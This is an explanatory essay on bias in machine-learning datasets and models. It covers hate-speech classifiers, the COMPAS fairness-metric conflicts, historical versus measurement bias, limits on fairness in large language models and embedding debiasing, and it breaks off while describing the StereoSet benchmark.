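# Alternatives to eliminating bias in datasets and machine learning systems

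## What does "bias" mean, and what would eliminating it involve?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that flags abusive comments, a developer collects thousands of comments, asks people called annotators to mark each one as abusive or harmless, and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule matching those marks. Researchers call this rule a model, or a classifier if it sorts things into classes.

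Complaints that such models are "biased" became common after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Among defendants with no later arrest, Black people were twice as likely as white people to have been wrongly rated "high risk". Much of the research that followed treats bias as a defect and tries to remove it, a practice called debiasing. But "bias" already had several technical meanings, and some describe things nobody would want to remove. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed these meanings in *Bias in Machine Learning* and sorted the sources of bias by whether they arise in the world, in the making of the data, or in the learning step. They used a separate term, model bias, for bias in the finished model.

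### Five senses of the word

Statistical bias is a property of an estimator, meaning a formula for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample. It is the gap between the formula's average guess and the true value:

$$\text{bias}(\hat\theta) = E[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

Suppose a box holds tickets numbered 1 to *n*, and someone draws one ticket to guess *n*. Guessing the number on the ticket gives (*n* + 1)/2 on average, which is too low. Doubling the number and subtracting 1 gives *n* on average, so this formula is unbiased, even though any single guess may be badly off.

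Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let a learning algorithm prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Hellström and colleagues describe the learning step as a search for the rule *f* whose answers miss the labels by the least, counted in squared errors:

$$\min_{f \in \Omega} \; \left[ (y_1 - f(x_1))^2 + \dots + (y_N - f(x_N))^2 \right]$$

Here each *x* describes an example, each *y* is its label, and Ω is the set of rules the algorithm may choose from. Infinitely many rules fit any finite dataset perfectly, most of them by memorising it, so Ω has to exclude some rules. Linear regression, for instance, considers only straight-line relationships. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference for some rules over others "bias", and for a long time people in the field usually meant this by the word.

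Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population or task it is meant to represent. If every photograph of a snowmobile in a dataset contains snow, a classifier can score well by detecting snow, and will then fail on a snowmobile in a showroom.

Annotator bias is a systematic tendency of an annotator, or a group of annotators, to label in a particular way. For example, someone who dislikes swearing might label a friendly greeting as abuse because it contains swear words.

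Social bias is a pattern in data or model behaviour that reflects stereotypes or unequal treatment of social groups. For example, in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) computed from Google News articles, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) explains what these have in common using the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of a bias as a violation of some relevant standard of symmetry. A biased coin, for example, breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, but this wrongs no one. The definition is too broad to settle many arguments by itself. It is useful when people follow Waters and Honenberger's advice to say which symmetry a system breaks and whether breaking it is bad in that setting.

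### Labels and error rates

Annotators disagree about abuse, but developers usually want one answer per comment, so they commonly reduce the votes to a single "gold" label. Everyone who later trains or tests a model on the data treats this label as true, though it may be wrong. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and took the majority vote. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

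Judged against gold labels, a classifier can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of abusive comments that it misses. How much either rate matters depends on the base rate, the share of all comments that are abusive, which is tiny for the worst kinds of abuse. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech made up 0.7% of tweets on average, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

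For example, suppose a hypothetical classifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. Given 10,000 tweets, of which 70 are hateful, it would catch 63 of the hateful tweets but also flag about 497 of the 9,930 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. On a test set that is half hateful, with the same error rates, about 19 flags in 20 would be correct.

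Questions of social bias enter when someone computes these rates separately for different groups. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or religion, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. In employment, credit and housing the law lists such attributes. Elsewhere, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out, the choice depends on local history and on what the model is for. A group fairness metric compares decisions or errors across groups. One of them asks for equal false positive rates:

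$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless}, A=0) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless}, A=1)$$

where *A* marks the group. Others ask for equal false negative rates, or for equal flagging rates regardless of what the comments contain (demographic parity). They are different demands, and when base rates differ between groups some of them cannot hold together.

### From the world to the delete button

Bias can get into the comment classifier before anyone has collected a comment, because people use some identity words as insults and any representative sample of their writing will include those insults. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, recount a finding by Dixon and colleagues that Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man". In the training comments,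 which came from Wikipedia discussion pages, "gay" appeared disproportionately in abusive remarks. Hellström and colleagues use the term "historical bias" for bias that comes from the state of the world.

Next, someone has to decide what the classifier should output. Of the five Twitter datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined, one labels tweets as racist, sexist or neither, another as harassment or not, and a third as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. A classifier trained on the first set of labels has no category for abuse of disabled people, however good the data. Hellström and colleagues propose the term specification bias for the effect of such choices. They add that some specification is unavoidable, because the alternative is recording everything observable.

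Sampling comes next, and low base rates make it difficult. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 140 hateful ones, so dataset builders have mostly searched for tweets with suspicious words. The racism-and-sexism dataset drew on tweets containing any of seventeen terms its builders considered hateful. Most of the tweets labelled sexist came from arguments about one Australian television show, and most of those labelled racist were anti-Muslim, so a classifier trained on the dataset learns from a narrow range of sexism and racism.

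Annotators can then introduce bias through the labels they choose. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies with politically and demographically varied participants. Those who scored high for racist beliefs were less inclined to call anti-Black language toxic and more inclined to see toxicity in African American English. Annotators who aren't hostile can also mislabel text because they don't recognize its dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

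The make-up of the annotator pool also matters when no annotator is making a mistake. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used 16,221 US respondents' judgments of 102,463 comments to simulate moderation by 20-person teams of varying make-up. Moderation removed 22.5% of the toxicity perceived by women when teams were 10% men, and 12% when they were 90% men. The simulation covers removal decisions, not classifier training, but training labels come from the same sort of judgment.

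Some researchers dislike the term "annotator bias", partly for this reason. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the objection that the term puts the blame on annotators and draws attention away from opaque dataset production and working conditions. The objection seems fair as a point about blame, but the tendencies are still in the labels, and developers have to address them.

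Training adds the inductive bias. Davidson and colleagues used a simple classifier that counts words and runs of up to three words. Its input doesn't include who is speaking to whom, so it treats an insult and a friendly use of the same word alike. They trained one classifier on each of the five datasets and ran it on tweets whose language resembled that of Black or of white Americans. One classifier labeled 17% of the Black-aligned tweets "offensive", compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones, and all five assigned at least one negative class more often to Black-aligned tweets. The only significant gap in the other direction was in one classifier's racism class, which it rarely assigned to tweets from either group.

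These differences are in how often tweets were flagged. Error rates couldn't be compared because the tweets had no gold labels. The Black-aligned tweets could in principle have contained more abuse, but Davidson and colleagues thought they probably contained less racist speech, since Black Americans are so often its targets. When they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap shrank in most cases but did not go away.

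Evaluation can hide all of the above, or suggest problems that don't exist. Tonneau and colleagues scored publicly available models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. The models averaged 87.2% on HateCheck (a suite of purpose-written test sentences), 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on a random sample of real tweets. The score fell partly because average precision drops when hateful tweets are rare, and partly because the models confuse hate speech with other tweets, especially those that are merely offensive.

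A good overall score can also hide unequal errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current large language models on 421 HateCheck sentence templates, changing only the group named. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95 on the full suite. Yet one of them, Hy4 Preview, had a false negative rate for hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points above its rate for the same statements about other groups. It tended to describe the statements it missed as personal dislike of an individual. Differences in false positives mostly disappeared once the sentences were identical. They had come from the test suite, which contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

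Finally, bias can arise when people use or interpret a system in inappropriate ways, which Suresh and Guttag (2019) call deployment bias in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. A score that works well enough to sort a queue for human moderators may do harm if it is used to delete content automatically. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the public models they tested were too error-prone for moderation without human review.

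### Wrong about the world, or right about an unjust one

Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often. She adds photographs of women until the sexes are balanced, and the detector improves. The other has a model that rates job candidates and scores women low. He also collects more women's records, but nothing changes, because his labels are human assessments of the candidates and the new records contain more of the same assessments. The example shows why "the data is biased" is a poor diagnosis, since it could mean either that the data has too few women or that the labels are flawed.

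Data can also be biased without containing any error. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish data that misrepresents the world, through unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement, from data that accurately records objectionable social arrangements. Arrest records can have both problems. They mismeasure crime wherever police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. Even perfect crime figures would reflect how a society defines crime and what it has done to its poorer districts. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest US firms by revenue), so image results for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have been accurate. Google reportedly changed its results to show more women.

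Hellström and colleagues describe this as a choice between the world as it is and the world as it should be. As a consequence, they point out, most group fairness metrics can fail to detect prejudice in the gold labels, because they count errors against those labels. If annotators have marked harmless African American English as abusive, a classifier that copies them perfectly has a false positive rate of zero for every group, so it passes the test despite being as prejudiced as its labels. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores the labels, but it assumes that the groups should have equal outcomes.

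Whether a model should include people's prejudices depends on its purpose. A researcher predicting which comments a platform's moderators will delete needs a model that includes the moderators' prejudices, but a platform deciding which comments deserve deletion does not.

### What elimination would mean

Eliminating bias from an estimator means choosing a formula whose average error is zero. Such a formula exists in some cases, as with the tickets, but not in all. An unbiased formula can also have larger errors overall than a slightly biased one.

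Eliminating inductive bias would mean using an algorithm that favors none of the rules that fit its training data. Such an algorithm would have no basis for classifying a comment that wasn't in that data.

A dataset is free of bias when it matches the population it represents. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a dataset's proportions for a single attribute differ from the population's, with zero meaning they are equal. Someone still has to choose the population, and a dataset that matches one may not match another. The HateDay dataset, for example, comes close to matching Twitter on 21 September 2022 but is less informative about other platforms or years.

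Eliminating bias is harder to define for annotators. If comments have a true label, it means recovering that label. But if whether a comment is "abusive" depends partly on standpoint, there may be no true label to recover, and researchers can only choose whose standpoint counts. Training annotators to agree does not solve this problem. Tonneau and colleagues trained theirs on detailed guidelines until agreement passed a set threshold, which makes labels consistent, but people can agree because they overlook the same things.

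Eliminating social bias could mean equal false positive rates across dialects, equal false negative rates across targets, equal flagging rates, or output that reflects some idea of a fairer world. A developer has to choose among these, and a classifier that satisfies one may fail another.

The alternatives to elimination start by accepting that the system is biased. Developers can document the bias, recording how they gathered and labelled the data so that others can judge where the data is safe to use. They can rebalance the data, changing how much each group or class counts in training. They can model the bias, estimating the tendencies of particular annotators or datasets and allowing for them in the calculation. Or they can surface the bias, showing users the skew in what they are looking at and letting them adjust. This last approach is central to what Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro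 call bias management.

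## Can a learning system be free of bias?

The case for living with bias is stronger if nobody can remove it, and researchers have given at least four arguments that nobody can. They argue that a learner with no preferences cannot learn, that fairness metrics contradict one another, that data alone is not enough to tell how its skew arose, and that general-purpose language models have too many uses to be fair in all of them. These arguments concern different kinds of bias and differ in strength, so proving one does not prove the others.

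### A learner with no preferences

Without inductive bias, as Tom Mitchell argued in 1980, a learner cannot classify anything it hasn't already seen.

A toy version of the comment classifier shows why. Suppose it checks only whether a comment contains a swear word and whether it contains the word "you". That makes four kinds of comment, and the training data has labels for two of them. Four rules fit those labels perfectly:

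| Comment contains | Training label | Flag either | Flag swear words | Flag "you" | Flag only the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear word and "you" | abusive | abusive | abusive | abusive | abusive |
| Neither | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Swear word only | none | abusive | abusive | harmless | harmless |
| "You" only | none | abusive | harmless | abusive | harmless |

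For each unseen kind of comment, two rules predict "abusive" and two predict "harmless", so a vote among them is a tie. A million more comments of the two labelled kinds would not break the tie. Labels for the missing kinds would break it in this example, but real text varies in too many ways for anyone to collect every kind. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 kinds of comment, and 20,000 training comments would cover less than 2% of them even if no two were alike. For each remaining kind, exactly half of the rules that fit the data would predict "abusive".

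A learning system needs some inductive bias, such as a preference for simple rules, no matter how much data or computing power it has.

The argument leaves open which preference to have, so it doesn't show that social bias is unavoidable. The table stays the same if "contains the word 'you'" becomes "is in African American English". All four rules still fit the training data perfectly, but three of them now treat people differently according to their dialect. The exception is "flag swear words", which is the only rule left if a developer forbids the algorithm to use dialect. That prohibition is itself an inductive bias, and here it removes a social bias.

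Ignoring dialect may not be a good preference. The annotators in Sap and colleagues' experiment called fewer tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect, which suggests that the information can also protect people. The computer scientists Gordon and desJardins treat selecting a bias as a search problem. That seems the right way to interpret Mitchell's result, since the developer has to pick a bias and can pick a bad one.

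### Fairness metrics that conflict

ProPublica objected that COMPAS had unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a "high risk" rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were accurate. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why a tool that passes Northpointe's test will usually fail ProPublica's.

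Northpointe's test uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them will reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of these (the false negative rate) and flags the rest:

$$TP = pN(1-\text{FNR})$$

These are the true positives. The false positives, *FP*, are the other people it flags. Since PPV is *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*), rearranging gives

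$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is *FP* divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend. Substituting for *FP* and *TP* makes *N* cancel:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

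For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 400 of them. With a PPV of 0.8, those 400 are 80% of all flags, so the tool also flags 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 20%. In the group with a base rate of 0.2, the tool flags 160 of 200 reoffenders and 40 of 800 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 5%. A non-reoffender in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

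The developer can shift this gap from one measure to another but cannot remove it. If the false positive and false negative rates are set to 20% in both groups, the second group's PPV falls to 0.5, so only half the people flagged in that group reoffend. If the PPV stays at 0.8 and the first group's false positive rate is cut to 5%, the system misses 80% of that group's reoffenders.

The real base rates were closer together. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Some critics of ProPublica said its cutoff for "high risk", 4 on a ten-point scale, was too low and proposed 7. The error rates were still clearly unequal at 7.

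*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that output a probability instead of a flag. It set three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, of the people in each group who get a given score, such as 30%, about that percentage turn out positive. Balance for the positive class means that people who turn out positive get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who turn out negative.

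The proof is short. Call the average score of people who turn out positive *x* and the average score of the rest *y*. By the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so in each group

$$p = px + (1-p)y$$

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$p_1 - p_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(x - y)$$

If the base rates differ, *x* − *y* must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every positive person must have scored 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. The only other exception is equal base rates, where giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions but does not distinguish between people. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by hand.

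According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers working on school and employment tests had found conflicts between fairness criteria by the 1970s. The paper adds demographic parity to the list of incompatible criteria. When base rates differ between two groups, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of these criteria: the same distribution of scores in both groups (demographic parity), the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same probability of the outcome in both groups at a given score.

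Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the data for two groups differs at all, no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because the model will always violate some criterion that isn't on the checklist. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates. But the theorem relies on counting any difference between the groups' data as a possible unfairness, so the violated criterion might be one that no court or customer would care about. Smola and Smola also show that the worst violation still possible shrinks as a well-chosen checklist grows.

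### How near is near enough?

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues rule out exact equality, which few people need in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if developers accept small gaps instead. For example, with Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, a hypothetical tool could have a false negative rate of 20% in both groups and a PPV of 0.82 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. Its false positive rates would then be 18.3% and 14.4%. Each of the three measures would differ by less than five percentage points between the groups, which many people would call fair.

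Bell and colleagues counted such combinations by computer for every pair of base rates, in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 with no gaps allowed, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with gaps of up to ten points allowed. They then searched five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans, for lists of people to select that would roughly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV without lowering the PPV. In 29 of 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive attribute, at least one list length worked.

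The size of the gap between groups' base rates isn't enough to predict whether any list will work. On the Ukrainian German-language exam, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, and no list worked. A task about travel time to work had a wider gap between racial groups, 21 points, but its base rates were nearer 50%, and lists containing anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people worked. Bell and colleagues suggest that a five-point margin is often workable when base rates differ by up to ten points, and sometimes when they differ by up to twenty, but they are unsure how well this generalises. Splitting people by both race and sex tends to widen the gaps and leave fewer solutions.

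A bigger limitation is that Bell and colleagues built their lists from records in which the outcomes were already known, so they showed that fair selections exist, but not that anyone can train a model to find them. They name training such a model as the next problem to solve.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. They write that developers cannot satisfy several group fairness metrics at once in real settings, "even to an approximation", and cite Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues for the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues did prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But "nearly" can mean quite different amounts for the conditions and for the base rates. A tool might keep its gaps to five points with base rates twelve points apart, as in the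 example above, without contradicting the theorem.

An equation from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, makes it possible to say how much unfairness is left over. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group:

$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times \left[P(A=1 \mid Y=1) - P(A=1 \mid Y=0)\right]$$

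Imbalance is a weighted average of the score gaps between people in different groups who have the same outcome *Y*. Miscalibration is a weighted average of the outcome gaps between people in different groups who have the same score. MSE is the mean squared error of the scores, and the bracket measures how unevenly the groups are spread across the two outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in these sums, so a small budget doesn't guarantee that every gap is small.

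Suppose two groups are the same size, and a score is calibrated within each and has a mean squared error of 0.15. Because the score is calibrated, all of the unavoidable bias takes the form of imbalance between the groups. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, people with the same outcome but in different groups get scores that differ by about 22 points on average. If the base rates are 51% and 39%, the gap is about 7 points, and halving the mean squared error reduces it to below 4.

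Bell and colleagues are right when tools are fairly accurate and groups differ moderately. Anthis and colleagues' remark fits cases where predictions are poor and groups differ greatly, but it is too strong as a general statement. They themselves list how far real systems can partly satisfy fairness metrics as an open question. The equation also implies that an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only turn one form of unfairness into another, whereas better prediction reduces the total.

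### One gap, two explanations

All of these calculations take the recorded outcomes as true, which is risky when the records are of arrests, as they are for COMPAS.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, studied this problem with simulated data, where the experimenter knows the truth because he wrote the equations that generated the data. In his terms, historical bias is a real difference between groups that should not exist, and measurement bias is a difference that exists only in the records.

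One of his examples is a bank that sees women repaying loans less often than men. Perhaps women really are less able to repay, because discrimination has left them with lower incomes. Or perhaps they are equally able, but bank clerks let men's late payments pass and mark women down as defaulters. In simplified form, the simulation gives each borrower a repayment score:

$$\text{recorded score} = \text{resources} - \beta A + \text{noise}$$

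Here *A* is 1 for women and 0 for men, β is the size of the bias, and the loan counts as repaid if the score is above average. The term β*A* could reflect women being less able to repay or clerks being lenient with men, and the records would look the same either way. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent in this model.

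Biased records and real differences in ability to repay call for different corrections. Baumann trained a classifier on each simulated dataset and tried several remedies, including hiding the sensitive attribute from the classifier ("blinding") and adjusting its decisions afterwards to satisfy a chosen fairness metric. When the clerks' records were biased, blinding and forcing equal approval rates both worked. Remedies that equalised error rates mostly failed, because they measured errors against those same records. A bank using one of them would conclude that its model was fair and accurate when it was neither. When the difference in ability to repay was real, equalising error rates worked as intended, and forcing equal approval rates made the predictions less accurate.

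Equal approval rates succeeded against the clerks' bias partly because Baumann made the bias a simple downward shift for every woman, which different cutoffs for men and women can undo exactly. He notes that such cutoffs would work less well against a less regular bias.

His other example is a college that admits students by test score, where one group scores lower. If the group's skills are lower because of unequal opportunities, blinding the classifier has no effect, since the test score already reflects the difference. If skills are equal and the test is skewed, the classifier does well as long as it knows each applicant's group, because it can learn that the same score indicates more skill in the disadvantaged group. Blinding it then creates unfairness by every metric Baumann measured and also reduces accuracy. A bank that found blinding helpful could therefore do real harm by recommending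 it to a college.

The college is in a better position than the bank because, in the simulation, its records of who went on to succeed are sound. If the test is skewed, students from the disadvantaged group will do better than others with the same score, and the college can check for that. The two explanations become impossible to separate only when the outcome itself is in doubt. This is common, since outcomes such as arrests, performance reviews and abuse labels depend on somebody's judgment.

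Evidence from outside the dataset can help. The bank could look at how its clerks treat late payments. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring case in which Sariola and colleagues resampled data until the groups had equal base rates. The result looked fair by the usual measures, but data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in the applicant's apparent group, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

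Evidence of this kind can show whether a difference is real, but not whether it is acceptable. Baumann borrows two opposing outlooks from Friedler and colleagues. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are accurate and differences in them are a legitimate basis for decisions. Under "we are all equal", the groups do not differ, so any measured gap is an error. Someone with a third view, that groups are born with equal potential but society treats them unequally, can accept every measurement and still want to correct for the gap. The argument from indistinguishable causes therefore allows corrections, but it rules out choosing one from the dataset alone.

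### Models with no fixed use

Courts use COMPAS for one purpose, and a county can check how it performs on local defendants. People use large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, to write emails, answer medical questions and screen job applications. Anthis and colleagues argue that this range of uses prevents a general-purpose LLM from strictly satisfying even one existing fairness metric.

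The first approach is unawareness, the policy of keeping sensitive attributes out of a model's input. Lenders often rely on it. When couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. A lender can at least delete the "gender" column from a table, but text has no such column to delete.

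Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and *so* had an easy time on a trip to South America. If the attribute to hide is national origin, deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence. Changing it to "a country" keeps the grammar intact but removes the reason the trip was easy, which is that Alice speaks Portuguese and probably went to Brazil. If the story goes on to describe how she reacts to other places, more of it will stop making sense. Attributes are even harder to hide when the text only implies them. Writers reveal their background through dialect and choice of pronouns, and LLMs can guess the age, sex and location of Reddit users from their posts.

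This seems right, and a useful language model would be hard to build from text that revealed nothing about anyone. But Baumann's college example shows that unawareness can itself cause unfairness, so losing that option may not matter much.

Another argument is that an LLM has too many uses to be fair in all of them. A group fairness metric compares rates in some population, and an LLM has no particular population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might meet. Chouldechova's equation helps explain why, since a tool with fixed error rates will have a different PPV wherever the base rate is different. The attributes that matter also change with the task, so removing every attribute that is sensitive in some setting would leave a model of little use. A bank may want gender kept out of a lending decision, but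 a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone writing an email about sexism at work needs a model that can interpret references to gender.

For some uses, a fairness metric has nothing to measure. Fairness to website owners usually means that a search engine distributes visitors among their sites equitably. If someone asks an LLM how coffee beans are roasted and gets a full answer, they may not visit any website, so there would be no visits to distribute.

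Anthis and colleagues also argue that fairness does not compose, meaning that a system built from fair parts can be unfair. Suppose an employer uses two automated screens, each of which would pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and so satisfies demographic parity. If both screens pass the same 50 men, but the second passes the 50 women whom the first rejects, then 50 men and no women pass both. Commercial AI products often chain models in this way, for instance when one model rewrites a user's request and another generates the image. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of historical groups that had been almost entirely white, and outsiders struggled to work out how the text had led to the images.

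This argument shows that certifying the parts is not enough, but the whole system can still be tested. The employer would notice the problem by counting the women who got through. Similarly, the argument from many uses rules out certifying an LLM as fair in general, but it is still possible to check how one bank's LLM treats that bank's applicants.

"Impossibility" is therefore a strong word for what Anthis and colleagues show. They acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks designed for general-purpose systems might get around them. Chouldechova's equation holds whatever techniques are developed, but part of Anthis and colleagues' case depends on the lack of any technique for changing how a model handles gender in one task without affecting the others. A better technique would weaken that part.

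They are also more hopeful than their title suggests. They think developers can make real progress by working with the people affected to test models for particular uses and harms. Repeating this for every use would take too much labour, so they suggest having AI systems generate test cases and grade the answers, but warn that the graders will have biases of their own. An LLM might even help to enforce fairness, if it can follow an instruction to apply the standard that suits the task. They also want the companies that deploy LLMs to share information about how people use them, because outside researchers can't design tests for uses they don't know about.

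## What happens when developers try to remove bias?

The impossibility arguments don't rule out removing a particular bias from a particular system. Researchers have tried this with word embeddings, language models, image collections, a health algorithm and résumé screening. Many attempts removed less bias than they appeared to, and some made other biases worse, but a few worked well.

### Subtracting gender from words

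A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm computes from the words that appear near it in text. Vectors for related words point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The differences between vectors also capture relationships, so "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that in an embedding computed from Google News, "man" minus "woman" also roughly equals "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

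They tried to remove such associations by projection debiasing, which has four steps:

1. Find the gender direction. They subtracted one vector from the other in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". The differences aren't quite parallel, partly because words like "man" have several meanings, so they took the single direction that best accounts for all ten. Call it *g* and give it length 1.
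2. Decide which words should keep their gender. They picked 218 words, such as "brother", with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They treated the rest as neutral.
3. From each neutral word's vector *w*, subtract the part that lies along *g*, and rescale the result to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

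4. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words are equally close to every neutral word.

Suppose that vectors have only three numbers, for gender (with female positive), care work and machinery. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "nanny" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "mechanic" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Step 3 turns them into (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so none leans towards "he" or "she" any more.

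This worked, by the measure Bolukbasi and colleagues chose. They generated the 150 word pairs that best matched "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers whether each pair reflected a gender stereotype. A majority said yes for 19% of the pairs before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The embedding originally completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and after debiasing it gave "physician". Its scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. However, the fourth step erases some useful distinctions, such as the fact that English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

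Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure and used a clustering algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. The researchers also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words, and it predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. For a second embedding, which Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender in one removable number, the results were 86% on the clustering test and 97% on the classifier test.

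The toy vectors show how this can happen. "Nurse" and "nanny" had a similarity of 0.96 before the subtraction and have a similarity of 1 after it, while "mechanic" has a similarity of 0 to both. A program that has learned to treat "nanny" as a female word will still treat "nurse" as one. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé classifier could learn from past hiring to prefer some words typical of men's résumés, then extend the preference to similar words without using "he" or "she".

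Some of this grouping is harmless. Nurses and nannies both look after people, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male, belong together for reasons unrelated to gender. Neither paper tested a finished product such as a hiring tool, so it is unclear how much damage the leftover associations would do. But Gonen and Goldberg did show that the debiased vectors were not gender-neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues had missed the problem because they looked for bias along the same direction that their method had removed.

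### Side effects in language models

A large language model processes text in a series of layers that compute vectors called activations, and developers can subtract a bias direction from these as well. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested two versions of this idea and two other methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used each method on each model to target four kinds of bias, one at a time: gender, race, religion and profession. After each of these 160 interventions, they measured all four kinds of bias, making 640 evaluations.

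The measurements came from StereoSet, a benchmark in which each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for instance, the stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotyped one describes a college-educated teacher, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items for which the model rates the stereotype as likelier than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage for which it rates at least one of the two meaningful continuations above the unrelated one. A combined score, ICAT, rewards both:

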